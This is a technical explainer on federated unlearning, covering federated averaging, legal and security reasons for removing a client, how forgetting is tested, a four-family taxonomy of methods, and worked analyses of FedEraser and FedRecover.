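# Families of federated unlearning methods: stored history, weight manipulation, loss approximation and reverse training

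## Federated learning and what it means to remove a client from a model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server sends the current model to these holders, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, which the server averages into a new shared model. Uses include next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard and a hospital model that predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*).

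Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of a client's data from a trained model, preferably without retraining from scratch. The field is young. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK*, counted 52 papers up to May 2024. Researchers commonly sort the methods into four families, which use stored training history, alter the model's weights directly, approximate the loss function by its curvature, or run training in reverse. All of them aim for the model that the other clients would have trained on their own, which needs to be defined carefully.

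### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the technique its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, a list of numbers wₜ (the model's parameters, or weights).
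2. Each chosen client k computes its loss Fₖ, a measure of how badly the model does on that client's data. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. The step size is η. The client repeats this for a fixed number of passes over its data.
3. The client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with and sends the server the difference, its update Δₖ. (Sending the new weights themselves comes to the same thing.)
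4. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples, and adds the average to the global model.

In symbols:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds, and n is the total for the clients in that round. If every client takes part and makes a single step using all its data, then Δₖ = −η∇Fₖ(wₜ), where ∇ is the gradient, and the round equals one ordinary gradient step on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues started from that case and cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting clients take many local steps before each averaging.

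McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update after applying it, and their averaging step does not require the sender's identity. This helps privacy but makes unlearning harder, because a server that discards updates has no record of what a departing client contributed.

Keeping the raw data with the clients does not guarantee privacy either. *Federated learning* (2025), from European Union data protection officials, warns against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. An attacker can sometimes use them to reconstruct training records or work out whether a given record was in the training set.

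### Why someone wants data removed

One reason is legal. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". A person can invoke it, for instance, after withdrawing consent, or when the organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The organisation may refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. Thirty-two regulators surveyed 764 organisations for the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) and found that some struggled to delete data even from ordinary back-ups.

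Legal scholars and regulators disagree about how far the right to erasure extends to trained models. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, found that retraining without the person's data is widely seen as the most compliant response, but that there is no agreement on whether a person can demand it. They cite Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 does support a request for full retraining, and the French regulator CNIL, which wrote that retraining is so expensive that a request "may in principle be rejected". CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* also accepts disproportionate complexity and cost as factors to take into account. A cheap unlearning method that demonstrably worked would weaken the cost argument, so how far the right extends depends partly on what is technically possible.

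The other reason to remove a client is bad data. A client with a broken sensor or careless labels can accidentally make the shared model worse, and a hostile client can do so deliberately by training on false examples (data poisoning) or tampering with the update itself (model poisoning). In a common attack, the client plants a backdoor by adding a small mark to some of its images and giving them a wrong label. The model then tends to produce that label whenever the mark appears. In these cases the operator wants the removal and the client may well resist it, so the operator can't use any method that relies on the client's help.

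Requests also differ in scope. Client removal takes out everything one participant contributed. Sample removal takes out particular records, such as a few photos someone uploaded by mistake, and keeps the rest of that client's data. Class removal takes out every example with a given label, whichever client holds it.

The type of removal a request requires depends on who the clients are. If each client is a user's phone, erasing that user's data requires client removal, whereas erasing a patient's data requires sample removal if the clients are hospitals. The categories can also coincide, as when only one client has examples of a class and removing that client also removes the class. *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) gives this example.

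### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning of any scope is judged against the retrained model, which results from running the same training procedure from scratch without the forgotten data. Ng and colleagues call this model the "gold standard" and define federated unlearning as removing the data's influence while performing as closely as possible to it.

Training involves chance, since the server draws clients at random and the clients shuffle their data. Two retraining runs therefore give somewhat different models, so the standard for unlearning is a distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning reproduces that distribution, while approximate unlearning only comes close to it. To define this formally, Romandini and colleagues consider whatever information an attacker could extract from a model, and compare its distribution for unlearned models with its distribution for retrained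 ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is zero for exact unlearning and below some small threshold ε for approximate unlearning.

Full retraining is the obvious exact method. Another is to split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion request means retraining only one shard's model. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, calls this the best-known approach at present, but it only helps an operator who chose it before training began.

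Retraining an ordinary existing federated model is often impractical. It requires the original clients to take part again, and some of them will be offline, gone or unwilling. It also uses the whole training budget again, potentially for every new removal request. These are the reasons to approximate retraining instead, but someone then has to check the result, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard mechanism for doing so.

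Shrishak questions whether unlearning should be judged by comparison with a retrained model. Two models can have similar weights even though they share no training data, so closeness to a retrained model does not prove deletion. Retraining is also random, which makes "indistinguishable from the retrained model" hard to define. That randomness is a better reason to compare against several retraining runs than to drop the comparison, because a departing client wants to know what the model would have been without its data, and retraining is the direct way to find out.

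### A running example

In a small example, three clients hold equal amounts of data and train a model with a single parameter w. Each client's loss is ½(w − c)², where c, the best value of w for that client, is 0 for client one, 2 for client two and 10 for client three. Client three is the target client, the one to forget.

The gradient of each loss is w − c. The average loss over all three clients is lowest at w = 4, the mean of 0, 2 and 10. Without client three, it is lowest at w = 1. Training starts from w = 0 with step size 0.5. Every client takes one gradient step per round, so its update is −0.5(w − c). The table shows the updates and the resulting global model over four rounds, alongside the same quantities for retraining without client three.

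| Round | Client one | Client two | Client three | Global model | Client one, retraining | Client two, retraining | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +4 | 3 | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 | 3.5 | −0.375 | +0.625 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −0.75 | +3.25 | 3.75 | −0.4375 | +0.5625 | 0.9375 |

After four rounds, the server's model is at 3.75. An unlearning method should bring it to 0.9375, or to 1 if the standard is retraining until the model stops changing.

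The example is easier than a neural network because it has only one minimum, so the remaining clients would end up near 1 from any starting point if they kept training. A neural network has many minima, and the one it reaches can depend on its earlier training.

### Why deleting the client's last update is not enough

Every client computes its update from the global model it has just received. Once that model includes one client's first update, the other clients' later updates depend on that update.

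Client two shows this most clearly. In round three of the original run it sends −0.5, because the model has already passed 2, the value that suits this client. In round three of the retraining run it sends +0.625, although the data, loss and step size are the same. Deleting client three's column would leave all of these altered updates in place, and deleting only the last entry in that column would also leave client three's earlier updates.

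Shrishak notes that even a single contribution from a client influences all future updates to the global model. Romandini and colleagues conclude that if the server goes back to the round in which the client joined and leaves out its update, every later aggregation becomes invalid. Discarding all those rounds would be close to retraining, and would lose what the model learned from the other clients in the meantime.

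Romandini and colleagues tested how long a client's influence lasts after it leaves by simulating a federation of 500 clients over 100 rounds. In each round 4% of the clients were active, and the target client left at round 50. When the clients held similar data, the model stayed more accurate on the departed client's records than a model that had never trained on them, and the gap persisted to the end of the run. When the data differed strongly from client to client (non-IID data), the measurable difference disappeared within a few rounds. Continuing to train without the client may therefore remove much of its influence when data is non-IID, and a method tested only in that setting ought to be shown to work better than continued training alone.

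### What each party can see

In centralised training one operator has the data, the model and the full training record. In a federation nobody does. Jeong and colleagues set out what each party has to work with:

| Party | Global model | Updates | Data to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | yes | every client's | no |
| Target client | yes | its own | yes |
| Remaining clients | yes | their own | no |

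The server can work from past updates without contacting any client, but only if it has stored them and can tell which client sent each one. Storing the updates takes a lot of space, and linking them to clients gives up some of the privacy that federated learning offers. Some systems also use cryptography to combine the updates before the server sees them, which makes the individual contributions unavailable.

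The target client is the only party with the data to forget, and Jeong and colleagues found that most methods put it in charge of the unlearning. But it has no access to the other clients' data, so it cannot check what else it is damaging. If it corrects its local model and sends the result as a normal update, the server scales that correction down by the client's share of the data, nₖ/n, when averaging the updates. It is also difficult in practice to ask a client that wants to leave to stay and do more work. Romandini and colleagues point out that a malicious client could use its part in the unlearning to plant a backdoor.

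The remaining clients hold the data that the model should still fit. They usually do recovery training, which is ordinary training rounds without the target client, to restore accuracy lost in the removal.

### How researchers test the result

Forgetting, which many papers call efficacy, is how completely the target data's influence is gone, judged against the retrained model. Fidelity is how well the unlearned model still performs on the remaining data and on test data that no client trained on. Efficiency compares the resources the procedure uses with those retraining uses, usually time and sometimes the volume of updates that clients have to upload.

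Fidelity is the easiest to measure, but comparing the unlearned model with the original can be misleading. If the departing client held most of the examples of some class, accuracy on that class should fall, because it would also fall if the model were retrained without that client.

The simplest test of forgetting is accuracy on the forgotten data. This accuracy need not fall to zero, because a model trained without the data can still classify much of it correctly. Romandini and colleagues trained an image classifier for 100 rounds on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, once with a particular client in the federation and once without. When clients had similar data, the model trained with the client classified 87.0% of that client's pictures correctly. The model trained without the client classified 76.8% of them correctly, close to its 79.4% accuracy on the ordinary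 test set. On a set of bird photographs, the figures were 99.5% with the client and 68.0% without.

Other clients have pictures of the same kinds of things, so a competent model generalises to this client's pictures too. In the CIFAR-100 case, successful forgetting therefore means that accuracy on this client's pictures drops from 87% to about 77%. Going much lower would damage knowledge that the other clients contributed. It would also let an observer identify the removed client's records, because the model would fail on them and do well on everybody else's.

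The running example has the same structure, with loss in place of accuracy. Client three's loss is about 19.5 at the trained model of 3.75 and about 41.1 at the retrained model of 0.9375, so forgetting should raise it. At w = −5 its loss would be 112.5, which alone would suggest more thorough forgetting, but the average loss of clients one and two would be 18.5, compared with roughly 0.5 at the retrained model.

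Class removal is the exception. A model retrained without any examples of a class does not learn to predict that label, so its accuracy on the class should be at or near zero.

In a membership inference test, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a given record was in the training data. The simple approach is to guess "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is below its average training loss. More elaborate versions train a second model to make the guess. Researchers often count the unlearning as a success if the guesses on the forgotten records are right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Shrishak considers the test unreliable because a well-built model may resist the attack even before unlearning, in which case a failed attack is not evidence of deletion. Running the same attack on the original and retrained models at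 least shows whether this is the case.

Another test uses a planted backdoor. The researcher has the target client train on marked, mislabelled images, runs the unlearning method, and checks how often the mark still triggers the wrong label. The rate should fall to that of the retrained model, while accuracy on clean images holds up. No other client teaches the mark, so any remaining effect must come from the target. This also makes the test less useful as a guide to ordinary data, where clients overlap and a tester has to tell memorised data apart from knowledge common to all clients. Romandini and colleagues expect backdoored samples to be harder to remove than regular ones, which would make the test conservative. Their own simulation gives some reason to doubt this, since influence faded fastest when clients' data had least in common.

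Papers differ in which of these tests they run. Of the twenty client-removal papers that Romandini and colleagues tabulate, eight report accuracy or loss on the forgotten data, seven use a backdoor and four run a standard membership inference attack. Four list no test of forgetting, though at least one of those relies on retraining and so has less need for one.

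## The four families and how they were grouped

The families differ in what information must be available when the removal request arrives and in what operation removes the influence.

| Family | What must be available | What removes the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored history | Past updates or past global models, saved during training | Correcting or subtracting saved updates, or going back to an earlier model |
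| Weight manipulation | The current model and a rule for choosing what to change | Deleting, resetting, rescaling or adding noise to weights, or to the updates that form them |
| Loss approximation | The slope and curvature of the loss at the current model | A calculated step to the estimated minimum for the remaining data |
| Reverse training | The data to forget | Training steps that raise the loss on that data |

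Stored history methods use the server's record of training to estimate what training would have produced without the target client. Weight manipulation removes the client's influence by changing particular weights, on the assumption that most of the influence is in them. Loss approximation treats the loss near a trained model as roughly bowl-shaped, so that its minimum can be calculated from its slope and curvature. Reverse training raises the loss on the target data, which training had lowered, by stepping in the opposite direction.

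In the running example, the global model is at 3.75 and client three must be removed. A stored-history method needs client three's four updates (5, 4, 3.5 and 3.25), and usually the other clients' updates as well. Weight manipulation might start from only the number 3.75. Loss approximation needs the slope (2.75) and curvature (1) of the remaining clients' average loss at 3.75. Reverse training needs client three's own loss, which only client three can compute.

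The updates and data still available often determine which family to use. A server that kept no updates can't use stored-history methods, and reverse training is normally impossible once the target client has left with its data.

### From seven kinds to four

Jeong and colleagues sorted the literature up to May 2024 into seven kinds of influence removal. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues gave four categories, which they attributed to "a recent survey". The survey in their reference list is the one by Jeong and colleagues, so the reduction from seven to four appears to be Wei and colleagues' own.

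| Kind in the 2024 survey | Methods | Place in the four families |
|---|---|---|
| Historical information | 15 | Kept |
| Gradient manipulation | 14 | Kept as "gradient or weight manipulation" |
| Loss function approximation | 2 | Kept |
| Reverse training | 4 | Kept |
| Knowledge distillation | 4 | Folded into historical information |
| Clustering | 3 | Folded into historical information |
| Multi-task learning | 5 | Not mentioned |

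The counts follow the order and wording of Jeong and colleagues' table of 52 methods. They are approximate because some methods combine two kinds. The remaining five methods either retrain more or less directly or apply only to Bayesian models, which learn a probability distribution over weights.

Wei and colleagues state that their four categories cover most existing methods. In this sample, those four account for 35 of 52 methods, about two-thirds, and adding distillation and clustering brings the total to 42. So the claim holds, but the families are very unequal in size. Loss approximation had only two entries in 2024, which is little evidence for judging a whole family.

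Some methods also fit the four families only loosely. In clustering, groups of clients replace the shards used in exact unlearning. Like stored history, clustering requires the operator to prepare before any request arrives, but it unlearns by retraining. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and Wei and colleagues mention it only as a way to recover performance. Multi-task learning, which trains the model to forget some data while keeping the rest, has no obvious place among the four.

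Changing the name from "gradient manipulation" to "gradient or weight manipulation" made it fit methods that act on weights. Jeong and colleagues divided their category into perturbation, which adds noise to gradients, models or training inputs; scaling, which shrinks the target client's updates and enlarges everyone else's; and pruning, which deletes parts of the model. Pruning acts on weights, so the old name was already too narrow. The new name also covers a 2025 method called NoT, which reverses the sign of weights, and Wei and colleagues' own method, which resets weights that matter little to the remaining clients.

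The wider name, "weight manipulation", could cover almost any unlearning method, since they all change the weights. To stay distinct, the family should include only methods that choose weights or updates and change them by a rule. Methods that train backwards belong under reverse training, and those that calculate where the loss minimum lies belong under loss approximation.

The two questions also help place methods that surveys classify differently. FAST, for example, removes malicious clients by subtracting their past updates from the final model. Jeong and colleagues list it with the pruning methods, while Romandini and colleagues put it with methods that recalibrate historical updates. It belongs with stored history because it requires the server to have saved every client's updates and works by subtracting some of them.

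### Removing influence and repairing the model

Most methods have two parts: influence removal, which makes the model forget, and performance recovery, which repairs the damage this does to everything else. Jeong and colleagues list the two separately for each method. They explain that undoing some parameters leaves others incomplete, and that accuracy loss is most noticeable when a method manipulates the parameters directly.

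Recovery can follow removal or run alongside it. In the simplest version, the remaining clients continue training the model to recover its performance. The unlearner can also add a penalty during removal that discourages changes to weights that matter for the remaining data. Some methods use distillation again, training the damaged model to imitate the original model's outputs on other data.

A method should be classed by how it removes influence, because the same recovery step appears throughout the field. Jeong and colleagues' table lists a few extra training rounds after removal for FedEraser (stored history), SecureCut (pruning) and a gradient-ascent method by Halimi and colleagues (reverse training). Sorting by recovery would group all three together, although they need different information and use it differently.

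The same tool can also serve different purposes in different families. Loss approximation commonly uses Fisher information, a matrix built from squared gradients, in place of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. EWC-SGA, one of the methods in the table, uses Fisher information only to protect important weights while it runs training in reverse, so it belongs to reverse training.

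An experiment by Wei and colleagues supports treating the two steps separately. They ran their method without its reset step, only fine-tuning the model on the remaining clients' data. The resulting model's accuracy still differed greatly from the retrained model's on the target records that the original model had memorised most strongly. Resetting 40% of the weights before fine-tuning brought the results close to retraining in about half the time. Resetting 60% or more moved both the time taken and the model's behaviour towards those of full retraining.

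As an exception, they report that fine-tuning alone was enough when the target client's data and the remaining data had no information in common. A test in that setting therefore reveals little about the reset step.

Wei and colleagues found that the original and retrained models lay in different basins of the loss (separate low regions with higher loss between them), and that even small changes to the original weights raised the loss sharply. They conclude that unlearning is closer to partial retraining than to a small correction. If that is right, getting a usable model depends a good deal on recovery. This complicates the division into families, because a method's family doesn't indicate how much it relies on recovery.

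### Other ways to sort the methods

Surveys have sorted the same literature in other ways. Romandini and colleagues sort first by what the model has to forget, then by technique. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sorts by who does the unlearning. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, divides exact from approximate methods. *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses five "paradigms": retraining, fine-tuning, label flipping, gradient ascent and historical models.

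The table shows where one method from each of the four families falls under these schemes. FedEraser corrects stored updates. Class pruning deletes the parts of an image model most specific to one class. Rapid retraining uses Fisher information to estimate curvature. The gradient-ascent method is by Halimi and colleagues.

| Sorted by | FedEraser | Class pruning | Rapid retraining | Gradient ascent |
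|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Stored history | Weight manipulation | Loss approximation | Reverse training |
| What is forgotten | Client | Class | Sample | Client |
| Whether the target client helps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact or approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate |
| Five paradigms | Historical models | No match | No match | Gradient ascent |

An operator handling an unlearning request will probably want to start from what has to be forgotten. In Romandini and colleagues' review, the methods that recalibrate stored updates all remove whole clients. This makes sense because an update mixes together everything a client trained on in that round, so the server cannot separate one patient's record from the rest of a hospital's update. The review's scheme is less helpful for understanding how methods work, because it puts gradient ascent and rapid retraining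 under the same technique, "gradient modification", although gradient ascent increases the loss on the target data and rapid retraining estimates where a minimum lies.

Grouping methods by who does the unlearning is useful for questions of trust and practicality. Liu and colleagues call unlearning passive if the target client leaves at once, and active if it stays to help. In passive unlearning, the server works either alone or with the remaining clients. An operator needs a passive method to remove an attacker or to serve users who, in Liu and colleagues' phrase, "request then leave".

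Each arrangement has drawbacks. A server working alone gets no fresh information from the remaining clients, which Liu and colleagues expect to hurt most with complex models or non-IID data. Involving the remaining clients helps, but it is slow when they are phones with limited bandwidth. Active methods depend on a client that may have no reason to stay, and Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker can ask to unlearn part of its data in order to strengthen the effect of the poisoned data left behind.

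This division doesn't follow the four families, since passive unlearning includes both FedEraser, which needs a stored record, and VeriFi, in which the server shrinks the leaving client's updates and enlarges the others. Liu and colleagues do record a "principle" for each method, but their labels don't always match those of Jeong and colleagues. For example, FedRecover uses stored updates to estimate curvature. Liu and colleagues class it with the curvature methods, while Jeong and colleagues put it under historical information.

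Whether a method is exact or approximate affects what an operator can promise a client or a regulator, but the distinction is less useful for choosing among methods, since most are approximate. Wu and colleagues already described approximate unlearning as the mainstream in 2023. Jeong and colleagues note that exact methods often depend on sharding, which tends to restrict them to simpler models. Liu and colleagues object that the distinction comes from centralised machine unlearning and may miss what is particular to federations. That is a fair criticism of it as a guide to design, though a client asking for deletion still has good reason to care whether the method is exact.

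Jin and colleagues' five paradigms overlap with only two of the four families. Fine-tuning in their scheme is close to what Jeong and colleagues count as recovery. In label flipping, the target client trains on its own data with random labels, which Wei and colleagues treat as a kind of perturbation. None of the paradigms covers curvature, even though Jin and colleagues' own method removes a client with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where its minimum lies.

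The more useful part of their paper compares twelve existing methods by whether they need extra communication, the target client, the remaining clients or stored models, and whether they come with a proof that the result is close to retraining. None of the twelve does well on all five counts, while Jin and colleagues' method does. But the comparison leaves out that their method requires the operator to train a simplified, linear version of the network from the outset, starting from a good pre-trained model. That model has to come from public data or from a trusted client that will never ask to be forgotten.

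## Correcting stored client updates

The simplest way to use stored history is plain replay. The server goes back to the initial model and adds the saved updates round by round, leaving out the target client's. This takes very little time and needs no work from the clients, but it usually gives a poor model. FedEraser and FedRecover, two early and influential stored-history methods, both correct the saved updates before adding them.

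### Why plain replay fails

In the running example, the saved updates of clients one and two average +0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.25 over the four rounds. Adding these averages in turn, starting from w = 0, moves the model to 0.5, 0, −1 and finally −2.25. Retraining ends at 0.9375, which is closer to the original model's 3.75 than to −2.25.

Round one is correct because the initial model contains nothing from client three. After that, replay leaves out client three's upward updates but keeps the other clients' responses to them. The error grows with longer training because, as the original model settles at 4, the remaining clients' updates approach an average of −1.5, so each further round of replay moves the model down by nearly another 1.5.

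*Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning* (Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger, 2025) derives the general form of this error. The expected gap between replay and retraining is a sum with one term per round. Each term is the step size times a difference, the remaining clients' average gradient at the original model minus their average gradient at the retrained model. In the running example the sum is 3.1875, the distance from −2.25 to 0.9375.

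They also proved that the gap stays finite however long training lasts, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But the proof assumes that each client's gradient approaches zero, which is plausible only when clients hold similar data. In the running example, client one's gradient approaches 4, and replay would drift without limit even with their shrinking step size.

Experiments show the same damage. Lang and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 25 clients for 30 rounds, then removed one client that had planted a backdoor. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replay removed the backdoor completely, but accuracy was about 11% lower than with retraining. On CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in ten classes, it was over 20% lower. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds and removed a fifth of the clients, and their replayed models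 did little better than random guessing. The longer training and the larger share of removed clients probably both contributed to the worse result.

### FedEraser: the old length in a new direction

Gaoyang Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced FedEraser, which they describe as the first federated unlearning method. During training, the server saves every client's update once every Δt rounds. To remove a client, it rebuilds the model as follows:

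1. The server adds the remaining clients' updates from the first saved round unchanged, since the target client had not yet influenced anyone.
2. For the next saved round, the server sends the rebuilt model to the remaining clients. Each trains it briefly on its own data and returns a new update Û. This calibration training uses only a fraction r of the usual local passes.
3. The server gives the new update the length of the saved update U from that round: Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û / ‖Û‖.
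4. The server averages the corrected updates, adds the result to the rebuilt model and goes back to step 2 until it has used every saved round.

The reasoning is that brief training is enough to find the update direction that suits a client's data, and the saved update supplies the magnitude that a full round would have produced.

The formula printed for step 4 appears to contain a mistake. For K clients with data shares wₖ, it reads

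(1 / ((K − 1) Σ wₖ)) Σ wₖ Ũₖ

The extra division by K − 1 is most likely a misprint. Dividing by Σ wₖ already turns the sum into a weighted average, so dividing again by K − 1 makes it too small. In the running example, the first round needs no correction, yet the formula would end it at 0.25, while retraining gives 0.5. With 20 clients, every step would be 19 times too short. Liu, Ma and colleagues state that their averaging is consistent with standard federated learning, which is true only without the extra factor. *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates FedEraser with a single division by K − 1, which is the ordinary average for clients of equal weight.

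With the ordinary average and Δt = 1, FedEraser does better than replay in the running example but still does not reach the correct model. The model has a single parameter, so an update's direction is just its sign. In round two the rebuilt model is at 0.5. Client one's new update is negative and its saved update has length 1, so its corrected update is −1. Client two's saved update has length 0, so its corrected update is 0. The average is −0.5, which takes the model back to 0.

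In round three, the model is already at client one's best value, so client one's update has no direction and only client two moves the model, to 0.25. In round four, the corrected updates are −1.75 and +0.75, and the model ends at −0.25. This is 1.19 from the retrained model, compared with 3.19 for replay.

The remaining error comes from the lengths of the saved updates. Client one's last saved update has a length of 1.75 because the original model was at 3.5, far from that client's best value of 0. At the rebuilt model's value of 0.25, a full step would have been only 0.125 long. Using only one parameter makes this a harsh test, because an update's direction in a real network carries far more information than a sign.

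The example also contradicts a remark by Liu, Ma and colleagues that FedEraser is the same as retraining when r = 1. Its clients do their full local training in every round, but the result differs from retraining because the server still rescales each update to the length of the corresponding stored update.

### How fast FedEraser is and how well it forgets

Suppose the original training took E rounds, each with P local passes over the data. Retraining repeats all E × P passes. FedEraser runs E/Δt rounds with r × P passes each, so its expected speed-up is

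(E × P) / ((E/Δt) × r × P) = Δt / r

For Δt = 2 and r = 0.5, the settings in most of the experiments, this is 4.

The calculation covers only the clients' computing. The number of messages falls only by the factor Δt, because shorter local training doesn't reduce it. Liu, Ma and colleagues ran their tests on a single workstation, so the speed-up would probably be closer to 2 in a federation of phones that spends most of its time on communication.

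The experiments used 20 clients and four datasets: Adult (census records), Purchase (shopping histories), MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the measured speed-up and the loss, in thousandths, on the target client's data.

| Dataset | Speed-up over retraining | Loss, original model | Loss, retrained | Loss, FedEraser | Loss, plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.4 | 5.26 | 5.49 | 5.42 | 14.5 |
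| MNIST | 4.8 | 0.385 | 0.785 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Purchase | 4.1 | 0.025 | 2.28 | 3.85 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 166 |

FedEraser closely matched the retrained model, with test accuracy differing by 0.61% on average. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser's accuracy was 0.562 and plain replay's was 0.408. On Adult, FedEraser's last-layer weights differed in direction from the retrained model's by an average of 4.0 degrees, compared with 10.6 for replay.

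The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser raises the loss on the target data by only about a third as much as retraining does. This suggests that some of the data's influence remains, although Liu, Ma and colleagues present the low loss as a good result. Accuracy on the same data does not suggest remaining influence, since it is lower for FedEraser (0.556) than for retraining (0.577).

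They also ran membership inference attacks, training the attacker on the original model's outputs. They scored the attacks by F1, which combines precision (the share of "member" guesses that are right) and recall (the share of members found). On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.951 for the original model to 0.629 for FedEraser, slightly below the retrained model's score. On Adult, it fell from 0.714 to 0.563, compared with 0.571 for the retrained model.

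As a baseline for these figures, an attacker who always answers "member" scores 0.667 if half the tested records are members. The attack scored barely higher than that on the original Adult model, so Adult is a weak test of forgetting. CIFAR-10 is a much better test, and there FedEraser did as well as retraining. Across the datasets, the attack's precision on FedEraser's models was about 0.50.

Saving updates less often makes the rebuilding faster but seems to weaken forgetting. When Liu, Ma and colleagues raised Δt from 1 to 10, accuracy on the target data rose by 2.3% on MNIST and from 81.3% to 93.7% on Purchase. They suggest that part of the target's influence stays in the model. The Purchase figures only weakly support this, because test accuracy rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model had mostly become better overall. On MNIST, test accuracy rose by only 1.2%, and on Adult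 it fell slightly while accuracy on the target data rose. These two results are consistent with leftover influence, though the effects are small. The speed-up at Δt = 10 was about 12-fold on MNIST and Purchase, well short of the 20-fold that the formula predicts for r = 0.5.

### FedRecover: estimating what each client would have sent

FedEraser still needs every remaining client to train in every saved round. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to avoid most of that work by having the server estimate the clients' updates. They intended it to repair a model after an attack, once the operator has identified the malicious clients, but they note that it can also remove an honest client that wants to leave.

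The server saves the global model and every client's update in all rounds. In FedRecover an update is the gradient itself, before multiplication by the step size. For each round of the rebuilding, the server knows the gradient ḡ that a client sent at the original model w̄, and needs the gradient the client would send at the rebuilt model ŵ. It estimates this as

ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

H is the client's Hessian, averaged along the straight line from w̄ to ŵ. It measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights. The formula is exact when the loss is smooth and the true H is used.

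In the running example, every client's gradient is w − c, so H is 1 everywhere. Client two's saved gradient in round three is 3 − 2 = 1. The rebuilt model is at 0.75 in that round, so the estimated gradient is 1 + (0.75 − 3) = −1.25. Multiplying by −0.5 gives +0.625, the same update client two sends in the retraining run.

The server can also work out H by comparing changes in the model and the gradient. In round one the original and rebuilt models are identical, so there is nothing to compare. In round two the original model is at 2 and the rebuilt model is at 0.5, a difference of −1.5. If client two computes its exact gradient at 0.5, it gets −1.5, while its saved gradient was 0. The gradient has also changed by −1.5, so the ratio of the two changes is H = 1. After the clients help with these two rounds, the server can complete the other two without them.

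| Round | Plain replay | FedEraser (Δt = 1) | FedRecover | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −2.25 | −0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

The number of entries in a neural network's Hessian is the square of its number of weights, far too many to store. FedRecover therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to approximate the product H(ŵ − w̄) directly. Its inputs are pairs of differences like those in round two. Each pair records how far the rebuilt model was from the original and how much a client's exact gradient differed from its saved one. The server keeps the last few pairs for each client, two by default. L-BFGS fits the curvature to these pairs and assumes the same curvature in all directions they don't cover. Two pairs determine H completely for a model with one weight, but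 constrain it very little for a network with millions.

Each client needs its own Hessian estimate. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one approximate Hessian among all clients, as an earlier method for detecting attackers does, could leave the recovered model with accuracy close to random guessing.

### When the clients still have to help

Estimation errors build up over the rounds, and the saved pairs go out of date. FedRecover therefore has the clients compute exact updates on four occasions:

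- **Warm-up:** in the first 20 rounds, to supply the first pairs.
- **Periodic correction:** in every tenth round after that, to refresh the pairs.
- **Abnormality fixing:** whenever any entry of an estimated update exceeds a threshold. The server sets the threshold from the saved updates, so that at most one entry in a million would have exceeded it in any original round. Only the client concerned has to respond.
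- **Final tuning:** in the last five rounds, so that training doesn't end on an estimate.

These are the default settings. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of omitting each step when recovering from an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. FedRecover cannot run without warm-up.

| Version | Test error, MNIST | Test error, Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Full FedRecover | 7% | 13% |
| Without periodic correction | 37% | 35% |
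| Without abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| Without final tuning | 9% | 18% |

In FedRecover's main experiment, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor in an MNIST model. The server combined updates by trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each weight's update before averaging the rest. FedRecover and retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, with a test error of 7%. On average, FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of retraining.

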